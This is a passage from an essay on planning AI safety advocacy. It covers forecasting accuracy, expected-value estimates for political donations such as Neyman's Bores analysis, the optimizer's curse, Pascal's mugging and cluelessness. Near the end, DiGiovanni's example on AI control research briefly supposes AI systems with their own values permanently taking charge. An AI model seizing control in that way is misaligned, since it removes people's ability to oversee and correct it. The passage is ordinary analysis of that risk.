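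Leicht's *Powerless Predictions* raises nearly the opposite worry, that sophisticated AI forecasts have had almost no effect on the strategy of the policy groups closest to the forecasters. Both worries could be right, because a scenario can discourage its readers without changing any bill. A forecast of the audit law published on an obscure website probably won't change anything either. The test matters more when a forecast is famous, or when the few people who will decide the outcome are likely to read it.

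### Does the outcome depend on people who wait for one another?

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people who might riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before he joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 joins him. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

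If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody else is willing to join a single rioter. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the number of rioters falls from 100 to 1. Granovetter pointed out that a newspaper would report the first event as a riot by a crowd of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker breaking a window while solid citizens looked on.

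Let *F*(*x*) be the number of people whose threshold is *x* or lower. If *x* people are rioting now, *F*(*x*) will be rioting in the next round, and the riot stops growing when *F*(*x*) = *x*. In the original crowd, *F*(*x*) is one more than *x* until everybody has joined, but in the altered crowd *F*(1) = 1, so the riot stops at one person. A forecaster would need to know nearly every threshold exactly to tell the two crowds apart, and no ordinary survey is that precise.

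In *Now Out of Never* (1991), Timur Kuran used the same idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. Under a dictatorship, people hide what they think, which Kuran calls preference falsification. Each person weighs the risk of being punished for open opposition against the discomfort of living a lie. The risk shrinks as the opposition grows, so each person will speak out once the opposition reaches a certain size. Nobody can observe these thresholds, and people may not know their own until the moment comes. A society can therefore be close to revolution while looking stable to the government, the dissidents and foreign experts. Some months after the Berlin Wall fell, pollsters asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. 5% said yes, another 18% said yes but not so fast, and 76% said it had taken them completely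 by surprise.

Kuran also explained why such events look inevitable afterwards. Once a regime has fallen, people have strong reasons to reveal grievances they used to hide, or invent new ones, so historians find plenty of evidence that it was doomed. Tetlock said at a conference panel that people often have little ability to predict events but great confidence in the explanations they construct later (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

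Support for a bill can work in the same way. Suppose one of six legislators would sign the audit bill once one colleague had signed, another once two had, and so on up to the last, who would need six. None of them will go first, so a pollster who asked for their current positions would correctly report no support. But if a seventh legislator signs unconditionally, all six follow, so counting her signature as only one would underestimate its effect by a factor of seven.

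This is encouraging for people who pursue long shots, perhaps too encouraging, because any failed campaign can claim that it was one person short of a cascade. Granovetter's model doesn't make cascades likely, and the altered crowd shows how easily one reluctant person can stop them. The Audit Campaign can test whether a cascade is possible more easily than an East German dissident could, because legislators will often say in private whose support they are waiting for. If the staff can write down names and conditions, they have some evidence that a cascade is possible. Otherwise, they should assume that the forecast is about right.

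### How accurate forecasts of AI have been

A forecast that passes all four tests could still be a bad forecast. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts on a particular risk, and others were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. Four of those 38 were about how well AI systems would do on three benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given the results that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

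Since 2025 the institute has also run a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a third set of forecasts, from a survey of 421 people, most of them junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. The table gives a selection from all three sets.

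| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (tournament) | superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | happened in July 2025 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 (panel) | experts 10% | happened in September 2026 |
| Longest software task AI can do with 80% reliability, end of 2026 (panel) | experts 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
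| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, end of 2025 (survey) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on Cybench, a hacking test, end of 2025 (survey) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 (survey) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem, 2025 (survey) | 2% | about 0.6% |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 (tournament) | experts $3.50 per kg, superforecasters $4.50 | $7.50 |

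Most errors in forecasting AI's abilities and revenue were underestimates. The most embarrassing concern the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a report on the panel's second survey, put the chance that AI would help solve one at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. More than 1,000 published AI researchers were even further off in December 2024, when their median date for AI solving a problem of that kind was about 2054, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). OpenAI's system solved one of the prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. Two months later, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Independent mathematicians checked all 17 million lines of the proof by computer, according to Williams's *An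 Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). Only a week before the result, forecasters had expected it in 2035, according to a remark by Yudkowsky quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Todd, who also forecast on the panel, expected faster progress than most but still underestimated it. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, but it reached 94% that September. He found that company leaders had been a little too optimistic, and that things they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. He blames part of his own error on not knowing, in early 2025, whether a recent acceleration would last. This is a reason not to treat every row of the table as a separate failure, since forecasters who misjudge one underlying trend will get many questions about it wrong.

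The experts have since revised their views, but not dramatically. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from that spring. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all desk work. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. In surveys of AI researchers, the median forecast for such systems had already moved from 2061 to 2047 by 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether that shift reflected real learning or the old habit of placing the event 15 to 25 years away.

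None of this evidence is directly about laws. The tournament's 38 answered questions concerned weapons, energy and AI progress. The survey came closest to policy when it asked whether OpenAI would raise the danger levels it assigns to its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise for hacking, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and OpenAI raised all three. Nobody could score a fourth question, about persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework. The Audit Campaign should expect the same difficulty scoring its forecasts, since a legislature might pass a law requiring something only partly like an independent audit.

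AI has advanced faster than forecasters expected, but that doesn't mean an audit law will arrive sooner too. The survey respondents who underestimated AI revenue by half also overestimated public concern about technology threefold. The tournament's participants were too optimistic about green technology, so experts aren't always too cautious about change.

Kahneman and Lovallo could cite the tournament as support. Individual forecasters failed to beat two crude formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts beat most individuals by a wide margin. An organization that can make only one improvement should therefore probably ask more people for forecasts and use the median.

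AI safety organizations may soon be able to get forecasts from AI systems instead of people. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes AI systems as roughly level with superforecasters on the institute's own test. In a contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a margin that could easily be due to chance, though Wilson (2026) notes in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that humans took the top four individual places. This makes ordinary forecasts easy to get, but it doesn't yet help with forecasting AI progress, because AI forecasters, like human ones, have underestimated its speed. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

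### Should probabilities of AI risk inform policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore forecasts of the probability that AI causes human extinction. They see only three ways to persuade a skeptic of a probability: counting past cases, deducing it from a trusted model, or offering one's own judgment. Knight distinguished much the same three.

Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can deduce from them how often large ones occur. Nobody has a comparable set of cases or a comparable theory for extinction by AI, so forecasts of it rest on judgment, and people's judgments differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, a quarter of the AI experts still put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it so close to zero that a graph can't show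 the difference.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no feasible track record could settle whose forecasts to trust. They imagine two forecasters who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same except that he never goes below 1%. Under the logarithmic score, which rewards a forecaster according to the logarithm of the probability he gave to what happened, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead.

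The two differ only on events with a true probability below ε = 0.01, which make up a fraction ε of all events. Their expected scores on those events differ by about ε, so the gap averaged over all events is about ε², or one ten-thousandth. Luck makes each score vary far more than that. Averaging reduces the effect of luck only by the square root of the number of forecasts, so detecting the gap takes roughly 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or 10⁸.

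The Audit Campaign has a milder version of this problem. Suppose one forecaster gives every bill like the audit law its true chance of 3%, and another always says 6%. The board would need roughly 450 such bills to be 95% sure that the logarithmic score puts the first forecaster ahead. There have never been that many, so the board can't use track records to distinguish 3% from 6%, although that difference is the campaign's whole effect.

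They also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who already fear AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also discourages very low estimates, because the penalty for an event that happens grows without limit as the probability a forecaster gave it approaches zero. Multiplying an unreliable probability by billions of lives can justify nearly anything, including a halt to AI development. They prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible.

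Their first commenter replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI would make things worse. And if a policy has to make sense when the risk is negligible, it should also have to make sense when the risk is high.

The scores published since then are also mixed evidence for the essay's argument. Narayanan and Kapoor said that if they had to trust anyone, it would be the superforecasters, but the superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI progress. However, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the answered questions and their views about long-term risk, which is what the essay would lead one to expect.

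A more basic reply is that people who refuse to write down a probability still rely on one. On the ranker's figures, a board that chooses the law over the technical manual is betting that the campaign adds more than one percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this, because their argument is about public justification. They don't object to companies and other private decision-makers using forecasts, but they deny that a state may restrict people's freedom because of a number that reasonable people can reject. So the board can use rough probabilities to choose its project, but its lobbyists would do well to leave extinction percentages out of their case for the law. They could argue that independent audits would also catch security flaws and false advertising, which doesn't require anyone to accept a forecast.

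### Has forecasting improved any decision?

In 2026 a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events, argued that effective altruists should stop funding forecasting. (Effective altruists try to use evidence to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of them fund or work in AI safety.) He estimated that they had spent close to $100 million on it. For that much money he expected concrete results, like the hens freed from cages or the malaria deaths prevented by other charities, but he could find no case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision. He thought forecasting survives because it's fun and has become part of the culture, and that people build platforms and then look for problems for them to solve.

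The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute disclosed his conflict of interest and replied that the institute had informed AI companies' policies on dangerous capabilities and advised senior US national security officials, but that most of the details were confidential. He could discuss one example. Participants in the 2022 tournament expected AI to outgrow most existing benchmarks within a few years, which helped inspire the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, to invite proposals for better ones. He thought it fairer to compare forecasting with think tanks and data projects, whose effects are just as hard to trace. He also conceded that typical experts and superforecasters had been disappointing on AI progress and that the field had far less influence than he had hoped.

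Other participants weren't satisfied. One observed that forecasts that influence decisions may make them better or worse, and that nobody had shown which they do. Another thought the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk might have weakened the companies' safety policies.

On the public evidence, the critic is right that nobody has shown that forecasts improved a decision. The benchmark program shows that they influenced one, and it may well have been a good idea, but we can't tell what the foundation would have funded otherwise. The critic's standard is also hard for other work to meet. He listed AI legislation that had passed or nearly passed among the tangible results of that work, but to credit advocates with those laws, he would need to forecast whether they would have passed anyway.

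Part of the trouble may be that forecasters answer questions that decision-makers weren't asking. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told the same Harvard panel that researchers often start from the academic literature when they should start from questions policymakers care about. Leicht finds that almost no one in AI policy has the job of turning predictions into strategy. He thinks safety advocates could have foreseen several of their setbacks in 2023 and 2024, such as the veto of a California AI safety bill, if they had taken their own predictions more seriously. He may be right, but he was writing after the setbacks, so Tetlock's warning about hindsight applies to him too.

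The Audit Campaign's board can apply Karger's advice directly. It should ask forecasters whether $6 million would raise the audit law's chances of passing by more or less than one percentage point, because on the ranker's figures the answer determines whether to choose the law or the manual. Asking whether the law will pass is less useful, since the board would probably make the same choice whether the answer was 3% or 5%. If the forecasters can't tell how much difference the money would make, the board will have learned from a few days' work that it has to choose on other grounds.

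## Estimating the expected value of a long shot

Suppose the forecasters tell the board that $6 million would add between one and four percentage points to the audit law's chances. The ranker can put that range directly into her expected-value calculation.

This method can favor a long shot over a safe project, because a large payoff can outweigh a small chance of success. Foundations that practice hits-based giving reason the same way, expecting a few big successes to make up for many failures. The method also measures every project in the same units, so a board can compare a law with a training course or an election. Outsiders can dispute each number separately, as with the audit law's four conditions.

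Few AI safety planners have published an estimate of a long shot's expected value in enough detail for anyone to check it. Eric Neyman is an exception, having set up a working group to rank political donations by how much they improve the long-term future.

### What a donation to Alex Bores would achieve

On October 20, 2025, Alex Bores announced that he was running for Congress in Manhattan. He was a state legislator and the sponsor of the RAISE Act, a New York AI safety bill that the governor signed that December. On the day of the announcement, Neyman published an estimate of the effect of a donation to the campaign. He gave Bores a 20% chance of winning and considered another state legislator, Micah Lasher, the favorite. Neyman needed to model only the Democratic primary, because the district is so Democratic that the winner is almost sure to take the seat.

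An extra vote changes the result only if the candidate would otherwise just lose. Neyman therefore began with the chance that Bores would lose by a small margin. In his simplest version, the winner's lead is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 percentage points, so it has a 1 in 30 chance of being under one point. Bores has a two-thirds chance of being one of the top two, and in that case a one-half chance of being the one who falls short:

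1/30 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/90, or about 1.1%.

A more detailed model of the candidates' vote shares gave 1.45%. About 90,000 people usually vote in this primary, so 1,000 votes is slightly more than one point. He settled on a 1.6% chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes.

He then estimated the price of a vote, starting from a rule of thumb that an ordinary primary campaign can win one more vote by spending another $100 on advertising. He admitted that he had no good source for the $100. He tripled it because this would be a well-funded race in an expensive city. At $300 each, 1,000 votes cost $300,000 and add 1.6 percentage points to Bores's chance of winning.

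He then made two adjustments. Early donations are worth more than late ones, because a candidate who raises a lot at the start finds it easier to get endorsements. Political operatives told Neyman that early money was worth two to four times as much. He stayed near the bottom of that range, since operatives have a reason to make donors feel hurried, and used 2.5 for launch day and 2 for the rest of 2025. He also took off 10% because a well-funded Bores might provoke the technology industry into spending more against him. For launch day, the cost of one percentage point is

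$300,000 ÷ 1.6 ≈ $190,000

$190,000 ÷ 2.5 ≈ $75,000

$75,000 ÷ 0.9 ≈ $85,000.

Neyman thought there was about a 50% chance that the true figure was between $40,000 and $170,000. He estimated $105,000 for donations made later in 2025.

That covers only the added probability. To value a win, Neyman guessed that the risk of an existential catastrophe depends by about five percentage points on whether the US government handles AI wisely, that Congress accounts for a tenth of this, and that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI. He doubled the result because Bores might go on to a more powerful job, such as a place in the cabinet:

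0.05 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.0002.

So electing Bores would cut the risk by one part in 5,000. At $85,000 a point, a hundred points cost $8.5 million, though Neyman noted that giving Bores that much would not guarantee a win, since the price applies only to the next donation. He estimated that $8.5 million could instead pay to train about ten people who would not otherwise have had careers in AI governance, and he thought those ten were probably worth substantially less than Bores in Congress. By December he estimated that donations to Bores were about 25 times as valuable as donations to a standard AI safety charity such as the Long-Term Future Fund, or about ten times as valuable for someone who cares only about preventing an AI takeover.

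He also considered the risk to donors' careers, which most planners would have left out. Political donations are public, and he feared that an administration might refuse to hire people who had supported the other party. He concluded that a technical researcher should still donate if her chance of wanting a government job, multiplied by her value there as a fraction of Bores's value in Congress, was less than 2%. He thought this product was at most 0.3% for a typical technical researcher. The threshold for policy researchers was 1%, and they were much more likely to want such jobs, so their decision was close. The numbers may be rough, but readers can substitute their own and see whether the conclusion changes, which they couldn't do with general advice to consider their careers.

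### An independent check and an update

The following month, Michael Dickens (2025) rebuilt the calculation in *Epistemic Spot Check*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought the calculation's structure was reasonable and kept nearly all of it. His main complaint was that Neyman had used single numbers where he should have used ranges.

Dickens spent fifteen minutes searching the research literature. He found one study that estimated the cost of a vote at $145, using elections from the 1990s, and a campaign mail experiment that implied an implausibly low cost. He kept Neyman's estimate of $300 per vote but set the upper quartile at ten times the lower. He also suspected that the 10% discount for provoking opponents was too small, but had no evidence for another number. For donations later in 2025, his middle 50% range for the cost of a percentage point was $36,000 to $380,000,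 while he inferred that Neyman's was $49,000 to $210,000.

Nearly all of the extra width came from uncertainty about the price of a vote, which Dickens thought another five to ten hours of reading would narrow. But he had checked only the part of the calculation that ends with Bores's election. He pointed out that donors care about the cost of preventing a catastrophe, which is much harder to estimate.

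Neyman revised his own numbers in April 2026, in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*. Bores's chance of winning had risen to 30%, but a donation now achieved much less. A gift of $3,500 would win about five votes, where in October he had expected about twelve, and would add a little over 0.01 percentage points. In October the same sum had bought about 0.04 points. Neyman gave three reasons. It was too late for donations to attract endorsements, the race had stayed close, and so much money was pouring in that each further dollar did less. His factors for these roughly reproduce the change:

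0.04 × (1 ÷ 2.5) × 1.5 × (1 ÷ 2.5) ≈ 0.01.

Meanwhile, he had raised his estimate of what a win would be worth. Some of the money was coming from Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates). Its backers include OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and it had named Bores its main target. Neyman's contacts in Washington told him that advisers were warning members of Congress to avoid AI safety in case they were targeted too. A win for Bores would make the threat look empty. Neyman still called the campaign the best available donation for making AI go well. He could be right even though the effect of a dollar had fallen by three-quarters, but a donor relying on the October figure in April would have been badly misled.

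### The primary and what it showed

Bores lost the June 23, 2026 primary to Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Super PACs that favor AI safety rules, including Public First Action, which Anthropic helps fund, had spent $19 million supporting Bores. Leading the Future had spent $8 million against him, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had contributed $10 million to support Lasher.

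The loss is very weak evidence against Neyman's forecast. Someone who gives a candidate a 30% chance expects him to lose. Suppose a donor was evenly split between thinking that Bores had a 30% chance and thinking that he had a 10% chance. The loss had a probability of 0.7 on the first view and 0.9 on the second, so afterwards she should give the first view

0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 44%,

down from 50%. A win would have moved her much further, to 75%, but it wouldn't have vindicated the estimate either. Neyman was estimating how much a donation would change Bores's chances, and nobody can rerun the primary without the donations.

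Parts of the estimate are easier to score. In October, Neyman had guessed that Lasher would get 35% of the vote, which was close. He had also guessed that a super PAC drawn into the race would spend about $2 million, a quarter of what Leading the Future spent. His April estimate of $700 per vote applied only to the next $3,500. If it had held for all of the $19 million, the money would have bought about 27,000 votes. In a primary of the usual 90,000 voters, Bores can't have had more than about 35,000, since he got a smaller share than Lasher. It's hard to believe that advertising supplied three-quarters of those votes, so most of the money probably bought votes at a far higher price, if it bought them at all. Anyone planning a large campaign should expect its later dollars to do much less than its first ones.

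It isn't even clear whether the attack ads hurt Bores or helped him. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, who said that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of the seat. Neyman also thought the ads helped him. But both men wanted the kind of rules Bores supported, and a little-known candidate would probably have gained support during the race anyway. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* includes a poll that put Bores one point ahead of Lasher after nearly $2 million of attack ads, but the poll came from Public First Action.

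The value of winning the race also depended on what the other candidate would do with the seat, which a planner should subtract just as she subtracts the default probability. Axios notes that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and Rogelberg reports that Lasher promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*, report that a week before the vote, the head of Public First, a super PAC that was spending millions to elect Bores, said of a possible Lasher victory, "We win either way." If Lasher does half as much for AI safety as Bores would have done, the direct benefit of electing Bores was half of what it would have been against an indifferent opponent. Electing Bores might still have been worth more than that, because he was a specialist who put AI first, or because his win would have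 shown that a candidate could survive the industry's attacks.

Neyman's second recommendation, Scott Wiener, did win. Neyman had rated a donation to Wiener, who wrote two California AI safety bills, at about 75% of the value of one to Bores. In November 2026, CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* projected that Wiener had won the seat in Congress, and his opponent conceded (Lopez, 2026, *Connie Chan concedes in congressional race to replace Pelosi*). But Wiener had led the June primary with 40.7% of the vote, so he might well have won without these donors.

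His race also shows why average spending per vote is a poor estimate of the price of one more vote. Mission Local (2026) divided the spending behind each primary candidate by that candidate's votes and got $61 for Wiener and $211 for Saikat Chakrabarti, who came third. A well-known legislator has many supporters who would vote for him if he spent nothing, so his average is low even if his next advertisement persuades nobody. A campaign could better estimate the price of one more vote by randomly choosing which households get its mail, just as the Audit Campaign could with its advertisements.

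### Why the highest estimate is probably too high

Neyman recommended Bores because the campaign ranked highest among many donations he had considered. That is a reason to distrust the figure, even if he assessed every option fairly. A project can rank highest because it is good or because the planner overestimated it, and usually both contribute. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse in 2006.

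Suppose the ranker estimates the value of ten projects that are each worth exactly 1. Her estimates are right on average, but each contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 2.5 on average. She will choose that project and expect about two and a half times the value she gets, even though none of her estimates was biased.

The standard correction, called shrinkage, pulls each estimate towards the average for projects of its kind, and pulls hardest on the noisiest ones. If true values have a mean of *m* and a standard deviation of *s*, and the error in an estimate has a standard deviation of *e*, then, for bell-shaped distributions,

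corrected value = *m* + (estimate − *m*) × *s*² ÷ (*s*² + *e*²).

In the Audit Campaign's case, the ranker has estimated the campaign for the law at 3 and the manual for auditors at 1. Say that projects of this size have typically turned out to be worth 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate for the law is very uncertain, with an error of 2, and the one for the manual has an error of only 0.5. Then

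law: 0.5 + (3 − 0.5) × 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 1.0

manual: 0.5 + (1 − 0.5) × 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.9.

The correction almost eliminates the law's threefold lead. If the error for the law were 3, its corrected value would be 0.75, which is lower than the manual's. The correction lowers the estimates for long shots most, because those estimates are usually the noisiest.

A similar correction applies to Neyman's claim that Bores was 25 times as good as a standard charity, though it makes more sense to shrink ratios on a logarithmic scale. If the standard charity is typical, and the errors in such estimates are as large as the real differences between projects, the correction halves the logarithm. This turns 25 into √25, or 5, so a donor who trusted the corrected figure would still give to Bores.

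So an expected-value planner can reasonably reply that the curse is a mistake in applying her method, and that she knows how to fix it. But she has to get the 0.5 from somewhere. A foundation with hundreds of finished grants can estimate it from how they turned out. The Audit Campaign would have to guess what past campaigns by small groups were worth and how much their values varied, and the choice between the law and the manual depends on those guesses. It should still make the correction, which would at least show that a three-to-one lead is not a comfortable one.

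### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment Yudkowsky named in 2007, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a vast number of lives in return. You don't believe him, but however small a probability you give his story, he can name a number of lives large enough to make the expected value of handing over the wallet positive. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness is reason enough to believe in God.

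Critics of AI safety often compare its appeals for money to those of Pascal's mugger. A common answer is that the danger isn't improbable, which will convince someone who accepts Christiano's estimate of about a 10% risk of AI takeover within a year. But a donor has to consider her own chance of averting the disaster, which can be tiny even when the disaster is likely.

By Neyman's figures, a $3,500 donation in April 2026 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of electing Bores, who would then have cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 5,000. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 1 in 50 million chance that the donation averts a catastrophe. If that catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the donation saves 160 lives in expectation.

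This differs from the mugging in important ways. The mugger can raise his promised payoff whenever you doubt him, but Neyman couldn't choose the world's population. He also didn't need to count future generations. A few votes sometimes decide an election, and people can estimate how often from past records. The probability is also small partly because the donation is small. A thousand such gifts would raise Bores's chance of winning by up to ten percentage points, though probably by less, since the later ones would buy fewer votes. If every donor ignored chances below one in a thousand, nobody would pay for a campaign that they would all be glad to have funded. A planner who wants to ignore tiny probabilities should at least apply her cutoff to the whole effort rather than to her own contribution.

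The defense is much weaker for the 1 in 5,000 estimate. If a good health charity saves a life for $5,000, then $3,500 saves 0.7 lives. The donation to Bores does better as long as electing him cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than about one in a million, so it would still come out ahead if Neyman's figure were 200 times too high. But his figure rests on a guess that one new member would make Congress 2% better on AI, and it's hard to imagine what evidence would distinguish 2% from 0.01%. When the stakes are this high, a planner can easily pick a number that seems modest but is hundreds of times too large.

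The Audit Campaign is in a better position than the individual donor because it hopes to raise its law's chances by three percentage points. The board is still exposed to a mugging through the value it gave the law. If that 100 reflects a belief that the law would help save trillions of future people, then almost any added probability will justify the campaign, and the ranker's work on the four conditions doesn't affect the decision. The board can test for this by redoing the sum counting only people alive today. If the recommendation changes, the board should know that it's relying on the trillions of future people.

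### When the effect might be harmful

So far the ranker has assumed that success would be good. Karnofsky, who argued that fairly ordinary measures give humanity a reasonable chance, is much less sure about the effects of his own work. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026) quotes a podcast in which he said it may be reasonable to be 60% confident of doing good with small-scope work. For efforts on the scale that draws people to AI, he thought the odds were worse than 51 to 49 and tended towards "50+ε%", or barely better than even. The article turns this into a 49% chance that he is making things worse, a number he didn't give. He also said he was excited to work on AI safety and thought it was a high-impact cause.

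Taken literally, Karnofsky's odds would overturn the ranker's advice. Suppose the law, if it passes, has a 51% chance of being worth 100 and a 49% chance of being worth −100, because it might, for example, give false assurance about dangerous models. The manual is a smaller thing, with a 60% chance of being worth 2 and a 40% chance of being worth −2. Then

law: 0.03 × (0.51 × 100 − 0.49 × 100) = 0.06

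manual: 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2) = 0.2.

The manual is now more than three times as good. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, which the board may have good reasons to reject. But the board can't use the original 100 without first considering how large the harm could be.

The Bores campaign shows several ways that political spending can have the opposite of its intended effect. The attack ads against Bores may have helped him. Brown and colleagues report that the millions spent supporting him let a rival, Jack Schlossberg, describe him as caught in a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic. And one reader of Neyman's October estimate, who wanted governments to ban frontier AI development, worried about Bores's remarks in favor of innovation. If Bores believed those remarks, he might resist a ban that an ordinary Democrat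 would accept, and a donor who wanted a ban could have paid to make one less likely.

An expected-value planner can handle all this if she can put probabilities on the harms. Anthony DiGiovanni, drawing on work by Jesse Clifton, argues that she can't if she cares about all the consequences of her actions, everywhere and for all time. Philosophers call this problem "cluelessness" when it leaves someone unable to say whether an action's total effects are good or bad. DiGiovanni traces it to unawareness. A planner hasn't thought of most of the ways the future could go, and the ones she has thought of, such as "AI takes over," cover an enormous variety of good and bad worlds. Clifton took such doubts seriously enough to step down in 2025 as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group.

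His example is research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing damage even if they want to. Suppose the research lowers the chance that AI systems with their own values permanently take charge by 2 percentage points. It raises the chance of a lasting future under benevolent humans by 1 point, under malevolent humans by 0.1 points, and of everything else by 0.9 points. If these futures are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0, the net effect is

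(−0.02 × 0.7) + (0.01 × 2) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = +0.0058.

If the future under benevolent humans is worth only 0.2, perhaps because they settle their values too hastily, the net effect is −0.0122. DiGiovanni thinks both estimates are defensible and that nothing justifies averaging them. He thinks a planner should hold a set of probability distributions and call one course better than another only if it has the higher expected value under all of them. Under this rule, the planner can't call control research better or worse than doing nothing, so he concludes that she should suspend judgment.

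The obvious reply is that the unknown effects probably cancel out, since they could as easily be good as bad. DiGiovanni answers that people discover the possibilities that interest them or that their friends discuss, not a random sample, and that nobody knows whether this bias favors good effects or bad ones. In 2021, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill accepted that the estimates are imprecise, but thought no reasonable person's range would include one as low as 0.001 lives saved per $100 spent on AI risk. DiGiovanni thinks this greatly underrates the ways such work could backfire.

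His argument is hard to refute on its own terms, but it supports inaction no more than action, because the total effects of doing nothing are just as obscure. He also accepts that people can estimate well enough for local aims, where the things they haven't thought of matter less. The Audit Campaign can therefore keep using expected value if it scores its projects on something bounded, such as whether auditors catch a dangerous model in the next ten years. It would have to defend that aim without claiming to know what is best for the whole future, perhaps by saying that its staff care about the people alive now and want them to survive.

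## Planning from means, partners and affordable losses

The ranker's corrected scores for the law and the manual are nearly equal, and the builder would rather not choose between them yet. She wants to see what work the staff could begin with the people and partners they already have.

Her approach, effectuation, reverses the usual order of planning. Sarasvathy often illustrates it with two cooks. One picks a dish from a menu, lists the ingredients and goes shopping. The other opens the cupboards and works out what she could make from what is there. Sarasvathy calls the first cook's reasoning causal, because it starts from a desired effect and looks for causes that would produce it, and the second's effectual. The Audit Campaign's staff were reasoning causally when they worked backwards from the president's signature.

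### Experts thinking aloud

The theory came out of Sarasvathy's doctoral research, which she designed with her adviser, Herbert Simon. As she explains in her short 2024 book, *Effectuation*, she looked for people who had spent at least ten years starting and running several ventures, including failures as well as successes, and had taken at least one company public. She wrote to all 245 who qualified, and 45 agreed to take part.

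She gave each of them seventeen pages of problems about an imaginary company that sold an educational game about entrepreneurship. Over two to four hours, they made ten typical decisions, on matters such as marketing, hiring and when to sell the company, while saying whatever they were thinking. She spoke only if someone fell silent for more than four seconds. Psychologists have used the same method with chess grandmasters, because people who think aloud have little chance to invent a tidy explanation afterwards.

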